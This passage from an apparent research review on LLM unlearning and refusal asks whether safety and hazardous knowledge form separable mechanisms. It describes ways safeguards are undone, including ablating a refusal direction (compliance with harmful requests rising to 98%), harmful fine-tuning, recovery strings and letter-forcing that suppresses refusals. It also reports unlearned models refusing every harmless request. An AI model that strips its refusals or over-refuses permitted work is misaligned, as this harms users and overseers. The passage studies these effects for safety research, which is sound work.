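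*Leak@k* (2025) seems to find the opposite. It added a fifth option, "Sorry, I don't know the answer", to WMDP's biology questions. The original model chose it 12.4% of the time, the RMU model 62.5% and the NPO model 94.2%. Gu and colleagues added a similar option, but their RMU model chose it only 8.8% of the time. The scoring may explain why the two results differ, since *Leak@k* ranks the options by the probability of their wording. Unlearning makes technical phrases less probable, which would make the apology the most probable option even if the model does not represent its own ignorance.

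A control by Gu and colleagues supports this kind of doubt. When they replaced "I don't know" with an irrelevant sentence about the weather in California, models trained with NPO and similar methods chose it about as often. When they shuffled the order of the options, the NPO model chose "I don't know" 19.2% of the time and the irrelevant sentence 17.7%, close to the 20% expected from guessing. These models had been avoiding the first four positions rather than admitting ignorance.

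### The vector that unlearning aims at

RMU's target vector is random. Dang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond forgetting*, asked what happens if it means something. They first trained a linear classifier to separate, say, true answers from false ones by their activations, and used its weights, scaled to length 1, as a concept vector v. They then trained the model to move each activation h₀ on the forget set to

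h₀ + c·v

where c sets the size of the push. If h₀ is (3, 4), v is (1, 0) and c is 10, the target is (13, 4). As in RMU, a second term holds activations on ordinary text where they were.

The table compares random vectors with vectors for truthfulness, sentiment and refusal. In the sentiment tests, the model labels sentences as positive or negative, and the sentiment vector points towards the wrong label. All figures are percentages.

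| Test | Model | Original | Random vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA (one right answer) | Zephyr-7B | 39.0 | 38.4 | 44.9 |
| | Mistral-7B | 28.2 | 28.6 | 34.1 |
| Negative sentences labelled negative | Zephyr-7B | 82.5 | 77.1 | 43.9 |
| | Mistral-7B | 95.3 | 93.9 | 55.4 |
| Positive sentences labelled positive | Zephyr-7B | 91.6 | 93.5 | 69.4 |
| | Mistral-7B | 89.8 | 6.1 | 36.0 |
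| Harmless requests refused | Zephyr-7B | 8.6 | 9.6 | 37.5 |
| | Llama-3-8B | 3.8 | 4.8 | 100.0 |

Unlearning lowered WMDP scores about equally in both columns. In the truthfulness experiment, for example, Zephyr's score fell from 54.4% to 25.6% with the random vector and to 28.2% with the truth vector. Across the table, the unlearned models scored between 24.6% and 34.0%.

With a random vector, most of the behaviours stayed close to where they had been, as premise 2 requires. Dang and colleagues explain this geometrically. In a space of d dimensions, the chance that a random vector has a cosine larger than ε with a given concept vector, in either direction, is at most

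2·exp(−(d − 1)ε²/2)

In 4,096 dimensions, the chance that a random direction has a cosine similarity above 0.1 with a given direction is less than one in a hundred million. A random push to the model's activations therefore almost never points towards truthfulness or refusal, though it can still disturb them in later layers.

A random vector can also do general damage. In one experiment, it made Mistral answer neither "positive" nor "negative" for 93.2% of the positive sentences. In another, Zephyr saw the name of a country and had to give its capital without being told that this was the task. A random vector lowered its accuracy from 24.6% to 11.2%, while a vector for that task raised it to 69.0%.

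With a concept vector as the target, the same method greatly changed dispositions, even on prompts unrelated to biology or hacking. Llama refused every harmless request it received. The training protected only how the model handles Wikipedia text, not how it responds to instructions, which may be why the effect spread so far. Premise 2 is therefore true, at best, only of unlearning with a target that happens to have no meaning for the model.

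Yet Llama's refusal rates also support the wider argument that safety and capability are separate. The model refused 4.8% of harmless requests when its WMDP score was 34.0%, and all of them when its score was 31.8%. Because the two scores are so close, how much the model had forgotten evidently did not determine how readily it refused.

These are refusals of harmless requests, whereas premise 2 concerns harmful ones. In their main results, Dang and colleagues report refusals of harmful requests only for a second method, which trains the model to ablate the vector instead of adding it. With a random vector, Llama still refused 98.1% of harmful requests, but its WMDP score fell by only 1.2 points, so it had hardly unlearned anything. With the refusal vector, refusals fell to 1.9% and the WMDP score fell from 58.7% to 38.4%, so the same training impaired both. The main results don't show whether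 a model still refuses harmful requests after a random vector has produced real forgetting, which is the most important evidence for assessing premise 2.

Gu and colleagues used the same effect by training a model that RMU had already altered to move its activations on the forgotten topic towards a refusal vector. The model then declined 60.9% of questions on the topic, and kept declining 45.4% when they asked again. Its behaviour also changed outside the forgotten topic, where its resistance to misleading examples rose from 51.6% to 71.4%.

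### Refusals that nobody trained

Ronchetti (2026), in *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models*, found that unlearning can increase refusals without any refusal in its training data or its target. The method makes dangerous text on cybersecurity less probable, and it limits the changes to directions that the model barely uses for legitimate questions in the same fields. Ronchetti tested four small models on 519 dangerous requests, each paired with a legitimate one. The models went on answering nearly all the legitimate requests. The refusal rates below follow from the compliance figures in the study:

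| Model | Dangerous requests refused: before | After | WMDP cybersecurity: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 77.5 | 96.1 | 49.3 | 48.0 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 69.4 | 76.7 | 41.1 | 40.6 |
| Granite-4.2-3B | 22.0 | 33.1 | 38.4 | 28.1 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 1.2 | 0.4 | 42.7 | 42.1 |

Refusals rose in the three models that already refused some of the requests, but not in SmolLM3, which had refused almost none. Ronchetti suggests that when training suppresses the technical answer, the model falls back on whatever else it was likely to say.

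As a hypothetical example, suppose a model gives a technical answer 60% of the time, refuses 30% of the time and does something else 10% of the time. If training makes the technical answer ten times less likely relative to the others, the weights become 6, 30 and 10, and the model refuses 30/46, or 65%, of the time. If the model starts at 89%, 1% and 10%, the same training changes the weights to 8.9, 1 and 10, and the model refuses only 5% of the time.

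Four models are too few to confirm this explanation, and SmolLM3 may differ from the rest in other ways. But the first two rows count against premise 2, because the training changed refusal but barely changed the knowledge score. Ronchetti acknowledges that the method mostly steers models towards refusing rather than erasing the facts. In Granite, where the WMDP score fell substantially, MMLU also fell, from 52.4% to 32.3%.

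Unlearning can also reduce refusals. Ronchetti's second method, which edits the weights in a single step without training, cut Gemma's refusal rate on dangerous requests from 69.4% to 59.2% but lowered the model's WMDP score by only two points.

### Refusing what the model no longer recognises

Even a perfect unlearning method might not preserve every refusal, because a model needs some knowledge of a subject to recognise a dangerous request about it. Barez and colleagues warn that removing such knowledge can leave blind spots in a model's safety mechanisms, so preserving those mechanisms may require keeping some of the knowledge that unlearning is meant to remove.

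Jiang and colleagues' requests show how much a refusal can depend on knowledge. The researchers replaced familiar names with formulas, trade names and technical synonyms, so that a request would look innocent to anyone outside the field. GPT-4.1 rated 72% of the requests as requiring at least some specialist vocabulary to understand.

A chat model that can identify C₇H₅N₃O₆ as the formula for TNT will probably refuse to help anyone make it. If unlearning then removes everything the model learned about explosives, the model may be just as disposed as before to refuse requests it recognizes as dangerous, but it will no longer recognize a request about this formula as one of them.

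If the user asks for instructions, losing the refusal may do little harm, because the model has none to give. A test like Jiang and colleagues' would count the reply as safe, although a test of refusals would count it as a failure to refuse. But suppose the user pastes in a set of instructions and asks for a translation. The original model would have recognised the substance and declined, whereas the unlearned model translates them because it needs only its knowledge of languages. Similarly, O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models had never learned dangerous biology but could use it when a passage supplied it.

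Saying that this model has lost its safety disposition would be misleading. A law-abiding pharmacist may sell a banned drug after forgetting that it is banned. One could test the model by adding to the request that the formula is for an explosive. If the model then refuses, it still has the disposition and lacked only the information that triggers it.

How often this happens depends on how much knowledge it takes to recognize danger. Recognizing that a substance is an explosive takes much less knowledge than making it, so a selective method might remove the instructions for making it without removing the fact that it is explosive. RMU isn't that selective, and the activations it scrambles may carry no usable sign of danger to later layers. Zhao and colleagues have a measure of whether a model registers harm. Applying it before and after unlearning would show whether that sign survives.

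Premise 2 is therefore most plausible for dangerous requests about subjects the model has not unlearned. On the unlearned subject, the more completely a method removes the knowledge, the less reason there is to expect the model to keep refusing.

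## Do the results together meet the conditions for a double dissociation?

A double dissociation requires testing both refusal and hazardous knowledge after each intervention. Dombrowski and colleagues tested both after removing refusal, but for unlearning, Łucki and colleagues provide results only for hazardous knowledge.

| Intervention | Model | Compliance with harmful requests | WMDP biology score |
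|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal direction ablated | Llama-3.1-8B | 0% → 98% | 73% → 74% |
| Harmful fine-tuning | Llama-3.1-8B | 0% → 73% | 73% → 73% |
| Unlearning with RMU | Zephyr-7B | Empty | 64.4% → 29.9% |

The empty cell should show how often a model still complies with harmful requests after unlearning has brought its WMDP score close to chance. None of the nearest results can fill it. Jiang and colleagues' Zephyr-7B had almost no refusals to lose before RMU. Dang and colleagues' Llama-3-8B kept refusing harmful requests but had hardly unlearned anything. Ronchetti's Granite-4.2-3B lost much of its general knowledge too.

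### One model and one set of tests

The results partly meet the first condition, that both interventions start from the same model. Llama-3-8B comes closest to being that shared model. Arditi and colleagues ablated its refusal direction, and Dang and colleagues applied unlearning to it using a random vector. The second condition is that both behaviours are measured with the same tests after both interventions. The results don't meet this condition, because the two groups used different tests and one of the required measurements is missing.

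*Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* shows that both conditions can be met in practice. The researchers removed different small sets of weights from copies of the same model and gave every copy the same tests. In Llama-3.1-8B, removing weights that help to write harmful answers cut its answers' harmfulness score from 0.55 to 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1, while its refusal rate rose from 85% to 99%. Removing weights that support refusal cut the refusal rate to 11% or 6%, depending on the method, and the answers scored 0.73 to 0.78 for harmfulness.

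The paper calls this a double dissociation, and the scores do cross, but the two behaviours it compares are refusing harmful requests and writing harmful answers, neither of which is a direct measure of knowledge. Fine-tuning on 30 harmful examples largely restored the harmful writing, which suggests that much of the knowledge behind it had survived. Removing the refusal weights also made the models worse at recognising harm. Llama began to call many harmless requests harmful, and Qwen2.5-14B began to miss harmful ones.

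### A test on which the model can't refuse

Even with the empty cell filled, the two columns would describe different situations. Researchers measure refusal with open-ended requests, which a model can decline, and knowledge with multiple-choice questions, which it normally can't.

Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026), in *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, measured how the multiple-choice format affects refusal. They made an open-ended version of each of the 3,668 WMDP questions by removing the answer options and rewording the question where necessary. Llama-3.1-8B replied to each open question ten times and Qwen3-8B eight times. About 10% of Llama's replies and 1% of Qwen's were refusals. When the same questions came with options and an instruction to reply with a single letter, the models almost never refused, even on questions that they usually refused in open form. The models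 also chose the right letter about as often on those questions as on questions that they never refused.

The instruction to give a letter affects refusal more than the options do. Epifantsev and colleagues took 154 questions that Llama usually refused in open form and answered correctly in multiple-choice form. Given the options without the instruction, Llama refused with a probability of about 0.5. Adding the instruction lowered this to about 0.05.

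These probabilities of refusal are estimates, based on how likely a reply is to begin with "I". "I" began 99.5% of Llama's refusals of open questions and only 1.7% of its other replies. But when a question comes with answer options, a reply could also begin "I think the answer is B", so the figure of 0.5 may be somewhat too high.

The letter format also changed Llama's activations. On questions that Llama usually refused, the activations' cosine similarity with the refusal direction was 0.11 to 0.12 in open-ended form and about 0.035 in multiple-choice form, close to the 0.03 for harmless prompts. Ablating the direction hardly changed the probability of the right letter. In Qwen, the difference in cosine similarity was much smaller, and it had refused few questions to begin with.

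Epifantsev and colleagues argue that choosing a letter actively suppresses refusal. To test this, they disabled the ten attention heads (parts of a layer that move information between tokens) that contributed most to the choice of letter. In Llama, the probability of the right letter fell from 0.77 to about 0.65, and the probability of a refusal rose from less than 0.01 to 0.05. Disabling random heads in the same layers had neither effect. But the rise in refusals was small, and refusal did not return in Qwen. The evidence that the letter format prevents refusals is much better than the evidence for how it does so.

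Scoring a model on the answer letter it picks is a sensible way to find out what it knows, because refusals can't hide the knowledge. But the refusal direction is barely active in this kind of test, so we would expect ablating it to leave the WMDP score unchanged. The score doesn't show how accurately the ablated model would answer the same question in its own words. Researchers could check this by asking the open-ended WMDP questions and marking every reply for both refusal and accuracy, so that both columns of the table describe the same situation.

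### Crossed scores and starting levels

The third condition requires the scores to cross and each spared behaviour to stay near its starting level. The scores could cross even if unlearning removed most refusals. Ablated Llama complied with 98% of harmful requests, so an unlearned copy that refused only 10% would do better on refusal, while the ablated copy would do far better on WMDP. But if the model had refused every harmful request before unlearning, the unlearned copy would have lost 90% of its refusals.

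The requirement about starting levels is therefore more demanding, and the results partly meet it. Ablation meets it for multiple-choice knowledge, since WMDP scores moved by at most two points, but ablated reasoning models became less accurate on harmless problems. Harmful fine-tuning preserved WMDP scores but lowered the quality of written answers. The unlearning results lack a measurement of refusal.

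### What the interventions removed

RMU fails the fourth condition, that an intervention remove the thing itself and not just its expression, because ablation restored all of the lost WMDP biology score. Łucki and colleagues also recovered much of it just by placing a string of text before each question, which raised the RMU model's score from 29.9% to 53.9%. They searched for the string using only six questions, which could not have supplied the answers to the rest of the test.

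Ablation doesn't clearly pass either. Arditi and colleagues tested their edited models with and without the default system prompt, a standing instruction that comes before the user's message. In Llama-2 this prompt contains safety guidelines. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests for which each edited model produced a harmful answer:

| Edited model | Without system prompt | With system prompt |
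|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 79.9 | 22.6 |
| Llama-2 13B | 61.0 | 6.9 |
| Llama-2 70B | 62.9 | 4.4 |
| Qwen 7B | 74.8 | 79.2 |
| Qwen 72B | 79.2 | 78.0 |

Written guidelines in the prompt apparently restored most of Llama-2's safe behaviour with no training. If knowledge that returns this easily was never removed, the same should be true of safety. One could reply that the edited model was only following an instruction, as it would follow one to write in French, and that following instructions is a capability rather than a disposition. Arditi and colleagues suspect that the prompt's content explains only part of the difference between model families, which may also differ in how they respond to system prompts.

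Ablation therefore partly meets the condition. It removes the usual route to a refusal, but in Llama-2 it leaves the model able to behave safely when told to.

### Knowledge and access

The fifth condition is that no account with a single process fits the results as well. The best such account says that a right answer requires the model to have the knowledge and to have access to it:

answer = knowledge × access

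On this account, both rows of the table concern the same thing, which is access to the model's knowledge. Refusal training and shallow unlearning reduce that access and ablation restores it, while the knowledge itself stays in the model.

The results for Zephyr-7B allow a rough calculation. The original model scored 64.4% on WMDP biology, or 39.4 points above guessing. Call both its knowledge and its access 1. After RMU it scored 29.9%, or 4.9 points above guessing, so knowledge × access had fallen to 4.9/39.4 ≈ 0.12. The same calculation for all three kinds of training gives:

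| Training | Knowledge × access after training | After ablation |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 0.12 | 1.01 |
| NPO | 0.11 | 0.51 |
| DPO (refusal) | 0.07 | 0.65 |

The account explains RMU very well, because ablation returns the product to 1. It also explains why a model trained to refuse scored as badly as the unlearned models, and why the same techniques recovered answers from all three models.

The DPO result also helps check the letter-forcing study. Łucki and colleagues counted only the letters A to D, yet their refusal-trained model scored only 27.9%. Forcing a letter gets past an ordinary chat model's refusals, but refusal training on a particular topic can evidently lower even a letter score.

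The single-process account has a simple explanation of the first row for ordinary chat models. If a letter test already gives full access, ablating refusal can't raise the WMDP score any further, so the account predicts no change.

The account explains NPO less well because the formula can't separate how much knowledge remains from how much of it the model can reach. A product of 0.51 after ablation could mean that all the knowledge remains and the model can reach about half of it, or that about half remains and the model can reach all of it.

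Access also can't be measured by a single number, because the RMU model could gain it by one measure and still lack it by another. Some of the text strings that Łucki and colleagues tried got the model to converse normally again, but its answers were often wrong and overconfident. The strings that recovered the most correct answer letters did not always restore its ability to converse.

Another difficulty is that when Dang and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B to ablate a refusal vector, its refusals and its WMDP score both fell sharply. A model that refuses less should score at least as well as before, so the training must also have damaged either the knowledge WMDP tests or the model's general ability.

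Ablating the ordinary refusal direction in a model altered by RMU would directly test whether refusal and unlearning block access to knowledge through the same mechanism. Łucki and colleagues removed directions that came from the unlearning itself, and these may be unrelated to ordinary refusals. If the WMDP score stayed near chance after the ordinary direction was ablated, refusal and unlearning would be separate mechanisms, though both would leave the knowledge intact.

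The study of harmful writing shows how researchers can rule out a rival explanation of this kind. A single tendency to decline could have produced its crossed scores, since a model that declines more writes fewer harmful answers. The researchers therefore removed the harmful-writing weights and refusal together, and wrote the first words of each reply for the model. Llama's harmful answers still fell by 82%, while its score on a trivia test fell by no more than five points, so a single tendency to decline need not be the explanation. For RMU, the single-process account fits the results at least as well as the idea that the knowledge has gone, so they do not meet the fifth condition.

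### Choosing an intervention for what it spares

The sixth condition is that nobody selected the interventions for producing the pattern. It is needed because researchers choose their interventions on language models, whereas a stroke damages whatever tissue loses its blood supply, regardless of what that leaves intact.

Arditi and colleagues chose each refusal direction partly for how little removing it changed other behaviour. They compared the model's predictions for the first token of its reply to 32 harmless instructions, before and after ablation, and rejected any candidate that changed them too much. But they did not use MMLU or WMDP in this selection, so the steady scores on those tests are still informative.

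With unlearning, the method itself builds in much more of the sparing, because RMU's loss penalises changes on ordinary text. Harmful fine-tuning has no such penalty, but WMDP scores still held up. So the first row of the table meets the condition reasonably well, but the second doesn't.

A search can find a selective intervention only if one exists, and searches do sometimes fail, as the one in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* did with factual knowledge. The search for harmful-writing weights largely failed in the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, where it could reduce harmful answers by only 47.5% before the model lost five points on the trivia test. The same search succeeded in the chat version, where the reduction was 92.2%, so the outcome depends on how the model is organised.

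The reply establishes that the two behaviours can be modified separately, but not that everything the search left unprotected survived. After the researchers removed the harmful-writing weights from Llama, its refusals of harmless questions about personal finance rose from 2.3% to 70.1%, though most of its general test scores hardly changed. The search had protected the model's answers to ordinary instructions, but that protection did not extend to harmless questions close to subjects it had learned to refuse.

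### Two units that both do both jobs

A perfect double dissociation can appear even when every unit of a network serves both functions and every intervention is clean. Take a network with two units whose activations are h = (3, 1), and suppose that later layers compute

refusal = h₁ + h₂ = 4

knowledge = h₁ − h₂ = 2

Each unit contributes to both quantities, much as all the words in Plaut's network shared its pathways. Ablating the direction (1, 1)/√2 removes the part of h along it, (2, 2), and leaves (1, −1), so refusal falls to 0 and knowledge stays at 2. Ablating (1, −1)/√2 instead removes (1, −1) and leaves (2, 2), so refusal stays at 4 and knowledge falls to 0.

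Damaging the units gives a different result. Setting the first unit to 0 makes h (0, 1), so refusal is 1 and knowledge is −1. Setting the second to 0 makes h (3, 0), so both are 3. A researcher who could only switch off units would find that every lesion changed both functions.

Someone who believes in separate parts can reply, with good reason, that the directions are the parts. Using units as the axes is an arbitrary choice of description, and rotating the axes by 45 degrees gives one axis for refusal and another for knowledge. Interpretability researchers often prefer directions to single units for this reason.

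However, defining a part this way weakens the claim considerably, because the claim no longer means that different components produce refusal and knowledge. A part in this sense is a pattern across units that the researcher identifies by its effects, so saying that refusal and knowledge have separate directions is close to restating that someone can change one without the other, which is separate modifiability.

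A researcher who is free to choose the edit can also separate almost any two quantities that depend on the activations in different ways. Suppose that knowledge were h₁, which is 3, while refusal stayed h₁ + h₂. Ablating (1, 1)/√2 would now bring refusal to 0 and lower knowledge to 1, but changing h₂ from 1 to −3 would bring refusal to 0 and leave knowledge at 3. A real model allows many more edits, because its activations have thousands of dimensions.

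The refusal direction is still a discovery about how models represent refusal. Refusals of fraud, bomb-making and hate speech might each have needed a separate edit, but in many models removing a single direction stops most of them. This provides little evidence about whether the units and weights involved do anything else.

### Three ways to read the evidence

The results leave room for at least three positions, and each has a good case.

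The case for a separable safety layer can start with the order of training, since a base model has the knowledge before it learns to refuse. Removing refusal from the finished chat model also leaves its WMDP score almost unchanged at sizes from 1 billion to 70 billion weights. Safety training itself seems to create separation. In the study of harmful writing, researchers could cut OLMo-3-7B's harmful answers by 38.5% after supervised fine-tuning and by 94.1% after the next stage, preference training, with a loss of up to ten points on trivia. Refusal had been ablated in both cases, so extra refusals can't explain the difference. The separation was also clearer in larger Qwen models than in small ones, which suggests that it won't disappear as models grow. The weakness of this case is that it relies mostly on short-answer tests of knowledge.

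Those who think safety and capability are entangled can point out that researchers find separation mainly when they look for parts that can be separated. Ponkshe and colleagues looked at the main directions of alignment training without first discarding those that other skills use. When they kept only the part of a maths training update that lay along these directions, the model gained more maths skill than when they kept an equally large part along random directions. When they did the same with a harmful update, the model also became more harmful than it did with random directions. The directions that alignment training uses most are therefore powerful for learning in general. Removing them from an update also reduced maths skill more than removing random ones did, while harmfulness fell at a similar rate.

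The damage that ablation does to long reasoning supports this case, as does the fact that a model has to recognise harm in order to refuse it. The case is strong against the claim that safety and capability have separate mechanisms, but much weaker against the claim that they can be modified separately, because two functions can share most of their mechanisms and still differ in one direction that determines whether the model refuses.

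The third position is that refusal training and unlearning are both forms of suppression. Łucki and colleagues give the best evidence for it. Ablation, a little training on unrelated text, the removal of a few weights and a fixed string of text all recovered answers from both kinds of model. On the biology test, each of these methods left RMU with a higher score than the model trained to refuse, so the method meant to delete knowledge was the easier of the two to undo. If this position is right, the second row of the double dissociation doesn't show a loss of knowledge, because both rows concern what the model does with knowledge it still has.

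Of the three positions, this one fits RMU best, but it describes particular methods and may not hold for every way of removing knowledge. The copies that Lee and colleagues trained from unlearned models mostly lacked the suppressed skill outright, just as models trained on filtered text lacked knowledge of dangerous biology. Experiments on suppression can't show whether such a model would refuse the same requests as one that has the knowledge.
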